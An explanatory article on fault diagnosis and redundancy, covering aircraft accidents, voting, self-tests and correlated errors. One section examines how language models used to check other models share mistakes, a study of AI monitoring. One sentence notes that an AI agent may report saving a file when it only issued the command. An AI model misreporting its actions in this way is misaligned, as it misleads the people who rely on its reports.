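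In one test, the researchers offset the wrist joint by 0.5235 radians, or 30 degrees, while its encoder kept reporting the old angle. MONSID detected a discrepancy and the controller stopped the arm. The error was not visible in the arm's resting position, so someone manually commanded the arm to unfold, which revealed it. The arm then moved through 38 poses while the camera tracked printed markers on the scoop. The software used this data to estimate the offset at 0.57 radians, about 2.7 degrees too high, and the arm went on to deliver its sample. Recalibration took 31 minutes. The team reports accuracies of 90 to 98 per cent over about ten trials, each using 15 to 40 poses.

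The recalibration assumes that all the error lies in the arm's geometry. If the camera had shifted instead, the software would have recalibrated a healthy arm to match the camera's error. The many poses could help expose this mistake, because an error caused by the wrist turns with the wrist, while one caused by the camera does not. The researchers did not test this. They injected only encoder biases into the arm, so the experiments also do not show how well MONSID would diagnose a failed motor or a bent link.

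### Faults in a sequence of events

Not every machine produces residuals. A pump controller may log only commands and simple readings such as "tank full". Engineers model such a machine as a discrete-event system, a set of states and the events that move the machine between them. The log records some events, but not the fault, such as a valve sticking.

*Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) uses a definition of diagnosability from a 1995 paper by Sampath and others. A type of fault is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, once n more events have followed the fault, every history that could have produced the log contains a fault of that type. This must be true for every way the machine could continue after the fault, not just the likely ones.

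A machine with two possible histories is enough to fail the test. Suppose a controller fills and drains a tank through its main valve, and a backup valve may silently stick shut:

| History | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| Nothing breaks | Open main valve, tank full, close main valve, tank empty, and so on |
| Backup valve sticks shut | Open main valve, tank full, close main valve, tank empty, and so on |

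The two logs stay identical forever because the cycle never uses the backup valve. If the controller instead opened that valve after every tenth cycle and recorded whether water flowed, a valve that stuck just after one test would fail the next. The fault would then show up in the log within 42 events, 40 from the ten cycles and two from the test. If the rules allow the test but don't require it, the fault is still not diagnosable, because the controller might never run it.

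To check a larger machine, engineers build a diagnoser, a program that lists every state consistent with the log so far and labels each one with the faults that could have led to it. If every state on the list carries the same fault's label, that fault has certainly occurred. Sampath and colleagues state that a fault is undiagnosable exactly when the diagnoser can cycle indefinitely through lists where only some states carry that fault's label, while the machine has both a faulty loop and a fault-free loop that produce the same log.

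They also point out that two controllers can achieve all the same goals while only one of them makes the faults diagnosable. They therefore propose choosing a controller that forbids sequences of actions that could hide a fault forever. But restrictions can also hinder diagnosis. If a controller shuts the machine down straight after a fault, the events that would have identified the fault may never happen.

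### Moving the machine to find out

A machine can also make a movement specifically to break a tie, which is the more common meaning of active diagnosis. The landing craft with one rangefinder can do this by tilting. If the ground is flat, tilting the laser by 20 degrees makes its path to the ground 6.4 per cent longer, while a constant offset in the sensor stays the same. Ignoring the craft's descent during the turn, the two explanations for a 5 km reading now predict different results:

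| Explanation | Reading when vertical | Reading at 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The ground really is 5 km away | 5,000 m | 5,321 m |
| The ground is 2 km away and the sensor adds 3 km | 5,000 m | 5,128 m |

The 193 m difference is easy to measure. But a test movement can distinguish only between hypotheses that predict different results. If the sensor multiplies every distance by 2.5 instead of adding 3 km, its reading at 20 degrees is also 5,321 m, so the tilt can't distinguish this fault from a working sensor.

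When many actions are possible, the software has to search for a good sequence. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes a planner that starts from an ambiguous state, assigns each action a penalty and looks for the plan with the lowest penalty. The plan's next steps depend on what the spacecraft observes. The planner abandons branches that have too high a penalty or never end. It also marks faults that no action or waiting could confirm or rule out, so the spacecraft doesn't waste fuel and time testing for them.

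*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) applies active diagnosis to a camera. In the simulation, a spacecraft navigates around an asteroid by recognising points on its surface. The spacecraft's vision may fail because the scene is moving too fast, the lens is damaged or poor lighting hides the surface. The software runs six tests on the images, including ones for the number of recognisable points, sharpness and apparent motion. For each possible cause, it simulates 30 scenarios to find out what the tests would show if that cause were present.

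To choose a movement u, the software scores how informative it would be under each possible fault i:

EI(u | i) = D(pᵢ, healthy) + sum over the other faults j of D(pᵢ, pⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the distribution of test results expected under fault i after the movement, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The software weights each score by the current probability of the fault, subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the planned path and searches for the movement with the best total. After the movement it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule:

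new wᵢ = wᵢ pᵢ(result) / sum over all faults j of wⱼ pⱼ(result)

With severe faults, choosing movements to aid diagnosis made no difference, because every method, including a simple set of thresholds, found the right cause within 0.4 seconds. With mild faults, only the method that chose its movements identified the cause in all three scenarios. Passive observation missed the fault caused by motion, and random movements did worse than chosen ones. Active diagnosis probably helps most with mild faults because severe ones already have distinct signatures.

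Two of the method's assumptions limit how far its diagnosis can be trusted. The software assumes that it can predict the test results from the craft's estimated position and attitude, which in this simulation come from the same camera. It also assumes that exactly one listed fault is present at a time. Suppose three faults start out equally likely, and the observed result has a probability of 0.6 under the first, 0.3 under the second and 0.1 under the third. Bayes' rule gives the first fault a probability of 60 per cent. If the real cause is not on the list, the three probabilities of the result might be 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001, but the rule still gives the first fault 60 per cent. The software would need a separate check on whether any listed fault explains the result well.

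### Whether the agent or its surroundings caused the failure

A learned agent may fail a task because it made a mistake or because the task was impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for distinguishing the two cases. AIProbe generates varied tasks in a simulator and gives each one to a search program that can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the search finds a safe solution, and to the environment if no solution exists.

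The researchers ran 10,000 tasks for each random seed in five simulated settings, using the normal agent and versions with deliberate defects. One defect removed information that the agent needed, such as the distance to another aircraft. These are averages over ten seeds for the four settings in which AIProbe could attribute failures:

| Setting | Solvable tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Normal agent's failures on solvable tasks | Failures with information missing |
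|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |
| Three agents sharing a space | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird, a flying game | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| Grid with lava squares | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |

In the lava grid, the normal agent failed more than two-thirds of the tasks, every time because the task was impossible, so more training would not have helped. In the aircraft setting, the defective agent did better than the normal one because it flew faster and so avoided some collisions. A count of failures would have missed that defect. The exact figures for the aircraft setting should be read with caution, because the paper's totals for the normal agent range from about 54 to 483 failures in different comparisons, without a clear explanation.

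AIProbe's verdicts depend on how well its search works. In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks and left them unattributed. With a 30-minute limit per task, it classified 817 Flappy Bird tasks as unsolvable, while a standard breadth-first search classified only 20. In the fifth setting, a two-legged walker failed about 7,900 tasks, but AIProbe could not attribute any of these failures because the physics simulator does not always give the same result for the same actions.

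Finding that the environment caused a failure, because the task was unsolvable, does not rule out a defect in the agent. The agent and the search also run in the same simulator, so an error in the simulator can lead to wrong results in both. A robot in a real warehouse could not use the method directly, because it would first need an accurate reconstruction of its surroundings at the time of the failure. That reconstruction would depend on the same sensors whose readings may be wrong.

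### Deliberately false signals

Mehta and colleagues exclude attacks from their analysis, as do most methods for isolating faults. One such attack, satellite-navigation spoofing, uses false signals to make a receiver calculate the wrong position, even though the receiver may be working perfectly. In *SoK*, a survey of faults and attacks in computer-controlled machines, Bulusu (2025) notes that spoofing can mislead a vehicle without changing any of its software.

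A signature matrix can include spoofing as another fault with its own column. For a drone that compares its satellite position with an inertial prediction, that column is the same as the ones for a faulty receiver and inertial drift. A second receiver would expose an ordinary fault in the first, but both may pick up the same false signal and agree. To tell spoofing from inertial drift, the drone needs evidence that does not come from satellites, such as camera images it can match to a map. Identifying the cause matters because switching to a spare receiver fixes a hardware fault but does not correct a false signal.

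Methods designed for accidental faults rely on assumptions that a deliberate attack can violate. A threshold such as three standard deviations limits how often random noise causes an alarm, but it gives no such guarantee about a signal that someone has designed. Bulusu notes that attackers have produced disturbances that look statistically like expected noise. Designers also tend to assume that separate sensors rarely go wrong together, whereas an attacker may affect several at once. Records of past breakdowns give a rough probability of a hardware fault, but the probability of an attack depends on who wants to interfere with the machine.

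A broken sensor and a falsified measurement may produce the same reading, but an intrusion may also leave traces in computer logs. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines such logs with readings from small-scale energy systems. The researchers tried their partly automated method on five cases, one of which was a false classification. Five cases are enough to illustrate the approach but not to estimate an error rate.

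Others compare what happens at the two ends of a communication link. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, put one detector beside the controller and another beside the machine. They prove that, under their model, faults and attacks produce different combinations of residuals, and confirm this in simulation. A false satellite signal is harder for this kind of design to handle because it enters through the receiver. If the measurement is already wrong before it reaches the link, both ends have the same wrong data.

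*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) also checks for faults at the machine's end, using a method that attacks on the link do not affect. The controller's end looks for attacks only while there is no fault alarm, on the grounds that detecting an attack during a known fault is unrealistic and unnecessary. This is reasonable if the fault alarm brings the machine to a safe stop. But a drone that has to keep flying with a damaged motor would have no working check for attacks until it landed.

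## Redundant units that check one another

A designer can avoid much of the work of isolating a fault by installing three copies of a unit and using the value that at least two of them agree on. If one copy differs from the other two, the system treats it as faulty and keeps running. This majority vote requires no model of the machine and no list of possible faults.

Suppose each unit works for a whole mission with probability R, and the units fail independently. The vote gives the right result if all three work, which has a probability of R³, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3R²(1 − R). Adding these gives:

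system reliability = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.99, the reliability of the three units together is 0.9997, so the chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. This assumes that the voter, the part that compares the three outputs, never fails. A voter that fails once in 10,000 missions would raise the total chance of failure by about a third.

Three units that vote are more reliable than one only while each unit's probability of still working is above 0.5. If units fail at a constant rate and are not repaired, a three-unit system lasts on average five-sixths as long as a single unit. Voting therefore suits an aircraft that mechanics can repair after each flight better than a probe that has to last for years.

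The formula counts any two failures as a loss. In practice, two units that fail independently will usually produce different wrong values. All three outputs then disagree, and the system can at least detect a fault. Two units that are wrong in the same way are much more dangerous, because the vote then rejects the working unit.

### Failures with a shared cause

Matching errors usually come from a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent units fail for one shared reason, such as a power surge, a software bug or a maintenance mistake. Engineers describe the risk with the beta factor, β, the share of a unit's failures that have a shared cause. The simplest model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit at once. If Q is one unit's chance of failure, three units with a vote then have:

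system failure ≈ βQ + 3((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 5 per cent, the shared part is 0.0005 and the independent part is 0.00027. Common causes therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk, even though they produce only a small share of unit failures.

| Chance of failure | No shared causes | 5 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Majority of three | 0.0003 | 0.00077 |
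| Majority of five | 0.00001 | 0.00051 |
| Majority of three, each unit ten times better | 0.000003 | 0.000053 |

Going from three units to five would cut the risk about thirtyfold if failures had no shared causes. With shared causes, it cuts the risk by only a third, because extra units don't reduce the 0.0005 risk from those causes. Once the units are reliable, voting can make a system at most 1/β times safer than one unit, or 20 times in this example. Separate power supplies, locations and maintenance crews would reduce the risk more than a sixth and seventh unit would.

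At these rates a shared failure happens about once in 2,000 missions, so designers rarely know β accurately and usually have to estimate it from checklists or from records of similar equipment. The simple model also leaves out causes that affect two units but not the third, as happened on an Airbus in 2008.

### The Perpignan accident

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The Airbus A320 measures this angle, called the angle of attack, with three vanes on its fuselage. Its computers use the measurements to stop the pilots from slowing into a stall.

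On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was checking the aircraft before returning it to its owner, Air New Zealand. David and Sartorius (2011), two investigators from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, report in *Hands across the sea* that workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days before the crash without protecting its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze while the aircraft was cruising. Albright (2016), who quotes the BEA's final report at length, writes that the two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew.

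The final report describes a vote that can reject whichever source differs from the other two, and the pilots do not see the result. Pilots discussed this passage in the forum thread *Airbus crash/training flight* (2010). The German accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015) gives more detail for an A321, a longer aircraft of the same family. The A321's flight computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject any that is too far from it. If two frozen sensors read 4 degrees and the working one reads 16, the average is 8, so the frozen sensors are 4 degrees away from it and the working one is 8 degrees away. As the gap grows, the working sensor always reaches the limit first.

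The A321's computers also use only sensors 1 and 2 for their calculations as long as neither has been rejected. If the A320's computers did the same, the correct reading from sensor 3 would have had no effect on stall protection even before the vote rejected it. This is consistent with the final report, which found that the two frozen sensors made the protection inoperative although sensor 3 was working.

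The pilots were trying to demonstrate that protection. Airbus's manual calls for the check at 14,000 feet, but they improvised it at about 3,000 feet, slowing down and waiting for the computers to intervene. The displayed minimum speeds were too low because the computers had calculated them from the frozen sensors. At 99 knots, sensor 3, which still worked, triggered the stall warning, but the aircraft did not use that sensor to prevent a stall.

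The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, fully nose-up as the aircraft slowed. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, the violent motion then made the airspeed readings diverge, which the flight control system treated as the failure of all three air data computers. It switched to a mode without automatic trim, and the crew did not adjust the trim by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

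Another comparison had shown signs of the fault. The A320 calculates its weight in two ways, one based on the angle of attack and the other on the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The two results disagreed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. The second calculation could reveal the fault in the frozen angle-of-attack sensors because it did not depend on them.

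A French directive for the A320, Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), had already addressed the risk that two sensors would read high together and cause the aircraft to pitch down. Something similar happened to the A321 in the BFU's report on 5 November 2014, as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after take-off. The angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft speeds up, and it soon dropped below the frozen readings. The computers forced the nose down, and the aircraft was losing about 4,000 feet a minute when the captain stopped the descent by pulling the sidestick fully back.

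The computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that worked, and the onboard fault display also identified it as faulty. Technicians on the ground suggested that the crew switch off sensor 3's data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at the angles from all three sensors and replied that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the protection shut down and the autopilot worked again. The technicians had no better sensor data than the computers, but they also had the pilots' description of what the aircraft was doing. Airbus responded by telling crews to switch off two of the three data units if this happened again.

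### Units that test one another

Computers can test one another as well as compare outputs. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) modelled a system in which each test ends in a pass or a fail. A working tester is always right, but a faulty tester may give either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. They proved that identifying up to t faulty units from the test results alone takes at least 2t + 1 units, however many tests they run.

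To see why 2t units are too few, take four units, A, B, C and D, of which up to two may be faulty.

1. Suppose A and B are faulty. C and D pass each other and fail A and B.
2. The verdicts from A and B could be anything. They might pass each other and fail C and D.
3. Now suppose that C and D are faulty instead. A and B pass each other and fail C and D.
4. The verdicts from C and D could now be anything, so they might pass each other and fail A and B.

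Every verdict is the same in both cases, so nobody can distinguish the two cases by analyzing the results. The argument applies to any system that can be split into two groups of at most t units each.

If 2t + 1 units all test one another and at most t are faulty, at least t + 1 work, and these all pass one another. A working unit passes only working units. So if each unit in a group passes the next around a loop, and one of them works, they all work. The group is therefore either entirely working or entirely faulty. Such a group of t + 1 units is too large to be entirely faulty, so all its units work and their verdicts on the remaining units are correct.

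By this count, a system needs five units to identify two faulty ones. Vanes do not test one another, but the same symmetry applies when their readings are compared. If sensors 1 and 2 agree and sensor 3 differs, the readings are consistent with either a single fault in sensor 3 or a shared fault in sensors 1 and 2. At Perpignan, better comparison software could not have determined which sensors were faulty without other evidence, such as the weight calculated from fuel.

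The system needs enough units, and each unit needs at least t testers. With fewer, all of a unit's testers might be faulty, leaving no reliable verdict on it. Suppose five units form a ring in which each tests only the next. If unit 1 is faulty, unit 5 fails it, and units 2, 3 and 4 pass the units they test. If unit 2 is also faulty, it may still pass unit 3, so the results can be identical. When one or two units are faulty, the ring can always identify at least one of them, so a technician can replace it, test again and continue. Identifying two faulty units at once requires at least ten tests instead of five.

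Preparata and colleagues note that if every test in the ring passes, either no unit is faulty or all of them are. Only the assumption that at most t units are faulty rules out the second possibility, and the tests cannot confirm that assumption. It has to be supported by other evidence, such as service records, an inspection or proof that the units share no power supply. Some part of the system also has to collect and analyse the verdicts, and the theorem assumes that this part works.

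The theorem also assumes that a working tester catches every fault. In their 1994 survey, *Probabilistic Diagnosis of Multiprocessor Systems*, Lee and Shin call this assumption a severe limitation, because experiments had found that more than 80 per cent of faults in real computers were transient or intermittent. Suppose a loose connection causes errors in a unit 10 per cent of the time. If three working neighbours each test the unit once, at unrelated times, the chance that all three pass it is 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

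Probabilistic methods deal with this by looking for the units most likely to be faulty, instead of requiring certainty. They can use repeated tests and do not need a fixed limit on the number of faults. But Lee and Shin point out that these methods usually need probabilities that are hard to obtain for real machines. The methods in their survey that allow for missed faults assume that test results are statistically independent, and a shared cause breaks that assumption too.

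### Byzantine faults

A faulty unit may also send different values to different receivers, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. For example, a worn transmitter may produce a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. Two healthy computers can then vote correctly on the values they received and still reach different results.

Three units cannot reliably reach agreement by exchanging messages if one of them is faulty. Suppose A receives a 1 from B, but C reports that B sent it a 0. A cannot tell whether B sent two different values or C passed on the wrong one. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that agreement despite t faulty units of this kind requires at least 3t + 1 units in total, so four for one fault and seven for two.

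A fourth unit, D, breaks the tie. A, C and D each receive B's value directly, pass it on to the other two and take the majority of the three values they hold. If C passes on a wrong value, A and D each still have two correct ones. If B is the faulty unit, A, C and D hold the same three values, so they make the same choice even if B's message was nonsense. Digital signatures relax the requirement for a fourth unit, because C can't alter a signed message from B without A detecting the change.

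Four units are therefore enough to agree on a value, but the value can still be wrong. The frozen vanes at Perpignan gave a consistent wrong reading, so their fault was not Byzantine, and a perfect agreement protocol would have delivered that reading to every computer.

### Independently written programs

Identical units can fail in the same way, so one remedy is to make them different. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system chooses an output by vote. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

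In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further test cases and compared their results with a reference program's.

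The individual programs were reliable, failing on average about 700 times in a million. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and in two of those cases eight versions failed. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some cases, such as unusual arrangements of points, were harder to get right.

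Voting still helped. Averaged over every possible trio of versions, two or more failed together about 37 times in a million, 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 600. The correlation in this experiment had much the same effect as a beta factor of about 5 per cent would have.

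Professional teams might have done better than students, and the size of the effect surely varies from problem to problem. But a difficult specification is difficult for everyone, and if the specification is wrong, every correct implementation will be wrong in the same way. Diverse software protects against one programmer's mistake much better than against a misunderstanding that all the programmers share.

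### Errors that language models share

The same question arises when developers use one language model to check another. Different companies train their models separately, which might lead the models to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

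| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |

Almost every pair agreed more often than chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer both got about 22 per cent of all questions wrong, and on 99.87 per cent of those shared errors they gave the same answer. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. An operator who picked one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

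Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than having the same developer, which raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by more than 5. So replacing a weak checker with a stronger one from another company reduces the number of errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to match those of other strong models.

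Random guessing is a weak baseline for these figures, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people also choose the same wrong ones. The answer key may be wrong on some questions, which would make models that answer correctly appear to share an error. This would affect accurate models most, since they make fewer real errors. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026, so its percentages may not hold for them.

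The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters just as much for a checker. Suppose a model and its checker each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, and the checker approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent of questions. At the 60 per cent agreement rate, they give the same wrong answer, and the checker approves it, on 2.4 per cent of all questions. If they tend to find the same questions hard and are both wrong on 12 per cent, the checker approves a wrong answer on 7.2 per cent of all questions, missing more than a third of the model's errors.

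Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models as judges in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

Adding more models does not restore independence either. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent expected from independent random rankings. Some of this overlap in rejections is legitimate, since a poor match for a job should rank low with every employer. Without separate evidence of who was suitable, the rankings cannot show how much of it is shared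 error. For models that judge other models, Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the error rate of each pairing against answers already known to be correct.

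## Built-in self-tests and status signals

The simplest checks that a unit can run on itself compare a result with a known answer. A computer can write a fixed pattern into its memory and read it back, or do a calculation whose result its designers stored in advance. Other checks run while the unit does its normal work.

| Check | How it works | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
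| Start-up test | The unit runs known sums and memory patterns before it begins work | A memory bit permanently stuck at 0 | A loose joint that opens only when the unit warms up |
| Periodic test | The unit repeats these tests in the gaps between tasks | A bit that sticks during operation | An error that comes and goes between two tests |
| Watchdog timer | A separate counter restarts the processor unless the program resets it in time | A program caught in an endless loop | A program that resets the counter on time but calculates wrong values |
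| Checksum | The sender adds digits calculated from the data, and the receiver recalculates them | A bit that flips on the way | A value that was already wrong when the sender added the digits |
| Two processors in step | Both run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs | A defective adder in one of them | A bug in the program they both run |

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory combined several of these checks in an experimental computer for missions of ten years or more to the outer planets. Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues (1971), in *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer*, describe its checksum. Every number b travels with four extra bits, c, which depend on the remainder after dividing b by 15:

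c = 15 − (b mod 15)

Each number b carries a check value c, which is 15 minus the remainder when b is divided by 15. If b is 100, the remainder is 10 and c is 5. The sum of b and c is always a multiple of 15, here 105, and a circuit checks this whenever a number passes between units. Flipping one bit changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 15, so the check catches every single-bit error. It misses errors that change the sum by a multiple of 15, such as one that turns 100 into 115.

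The code stays valid when the computer adds two numbers, so it can detect errors in arithmetic as well as in transmission. Bit-by-bit logic operations do not preserve the code, so STAR ran two copies of its logic processor and compared their results. Each memory location also held check digits for its own address, so the computer could detect when a valid number had been fetched from the wrong location.

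### Self-checking circuits

A checking circuit can break too, and the worst way for it to break is with its output stuck at "no fault". Engineers therefore design self-checking circuits, which have two properties for a stated list of faults:

- A circuit is fault-secure if no fault on the list can make it produce a wrong output that looks valid. Its output is either right or recognisably invalid.
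- A circuit is self-testing if, for every fault on the list, some input that occurs in normal operation makes the output invalid, so the fault shows up in use.

STAR's status signals each used two wires, exactly one of which should carry a 1. Suppose 10 means healthy and 01 means faulty, and the first wire sticks at 1. A healthy signal still arrives correctly as 10, but a fault signal arrives as 11, which is invalid, so the link is fault-secure against this defect. It is self-testing, however, only if fault signals occur in normal use. If the unit stays healthy for years, the stuck wire goes undetected, and if the second wire then sticks at 0, every signal will arrive as 10, even when the unit is faulty. An occasional test signal of 01 would expose the first defect before the second occurs.

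The signal can also be wrong when the wires work, if the circuit that generates it always produces 10. STAR duplicated that circuit in every unit. A separate processor read the signals and switched in spare units. The designers protected that processor by running three copies of it at once.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to a faulty air-data unit combined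 with a flaw in the software that used its readings.

The A330 has three of these units, which supply airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and attitude. Two minutes before the first pitch-down, unit 1 began mixing brief wrong values, or spikes, with correct ones. Its processor labels each value with the quantity it represents, and it was intermittently putting the label for one quantity on the value of another. The true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees, but the unit sent some angle-of-attack readings of 50.6 degrees and marked them as valid.

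None of its self-tests was designed for this fault, ATSB found, although several covered neighbouring ones:

- Range checks looked for impossible values. They ran before the processor attached the labels, and most of the spikes were within the permitted range anyway.
- A wraparound test sent alternating 1s and 0s to the output lines and read them back. It tested the transmitters with this dummy value and never with real flight data.
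- A comparison with the other two units ran only during take-off.
- A check of the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch needed inertial data, which the same fault had made invalid.

The unit detected part of the problem, flagging its inertial data as invalid and raising a fault message about them. The wraparound test probably also failed briefly when the spikes began, but this produced a maintenance message that the aircraft does not show to pilots. Without a message about the air data, the pilots had no reason to switch off that part of the unit.

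The fault also corrupted the unit's reports about itself. Investigators found no fault messages in its memory, but during the flight it had sent false ones about the heating of the air-data probes. This probably happened because fault reports left the unit by the same route as flight data and were mislabelled in the same way. A checksum covering each value and its label together, calculated before the two could be separated, would probably have exposed the mislabelling.

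In 1992 the manufacturer estimated that the self-tests would detect 93.5 per cent of failures in the whole unit and 98.5 per cent of failures in the processor module, where this fault almost certainly arose. Its analysis considered hardware failures one at a time and did not list frequent spikes among their effects.

The other two units worked normally throughout, so the flight control computers had two good readings to set against the bad one. They normally used the average of readings 1 and 2. If either moved too far from the median of the three, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, and if it stayed there for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. A single short spike therefore had no effect. But when the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers accepted the next reading without checking it. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with these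 values:

| Time after first spike | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | 26°, the average |
| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean a stall, so the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down.

Each flight control computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel that checks it. Both channels received the same wrong angle. The pitch-down had already begun when they disagreed, and they disagreed only because they sampled the readings at slightly different moments. The resulting messages reported faults in the flight control computers, which were working as designed. The pilots followed the displayed instructions and reset one of the computers.

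The ATSB knows of three cases of this fault in over 128 million hours of operation, or one per 43 million hours. Two of the three involved the same unit. With more than 8,000 units in service, the chance of that happening at random is about 1 in 2,700, which supports the investigators' view that this unit had a hardware weakness of its own. They never found the weakness or its trigger. Airbus redesigned the filter, and the unit's manufacturer improved the self-tests. When a different unit failed in the same way that December, the pilots had a new procedure and switched off its air data within 28 seconds.

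### Signals that report the command

A status signal can mislead people even when it works as designed. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off excess pressure and then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the command to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

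The operators also thought the system was too full, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the reactor core uncovered, and it overheated. The Commission concluded that the full supply would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

Several steps lie between a command and its purpose, and a designer can put the sensor at any of them:

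| What the sensor measures | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The command to close | A broken wire, a dead actuator or a jammed valve |
| The position of the valve's stem | A stem that has broken away from the part that blocks the flow |
| The flow through the valve | A leak somewhere else |
| The water level over the core | The level sensor itself |

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* states that a command to close a valve is not an adequate proxy for the valve's position. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's action plan called for control rooms to show valve positions, according to the NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Engineers also tried listening for the steam that an open valve releases. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* describes tests in which six types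 of valve were between 100 and 1,000 times louder open than shut.

The general rule is to measure the end state, the quantity the system exists to deliver, with a sensor that does not depend on the command. This catches the most faults, but it may catch them late, and it does little to locate them because a low water level can have many causes. A plant therefore also needs the intermediate signals. The rule also applies to software, where an AI agent may report that it has saved a file when it has only issued the command to save it.

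### Processors that give wrong answers without an error

Checking a result is harder when nobody knows the correct number in advance. A processor with a small manufacturing defect or a worn circuit may get some calculations wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

In 2021, *Cores that don't count*, by Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google, reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines silently miscalculate. The same year, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta, traced a set of missing files to one core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The software used that calculation to work out file sizes and skipped files that appeared to be empty. The core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly, so a self-test would have caught the fault only if it included a calculation the core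 got wrong.

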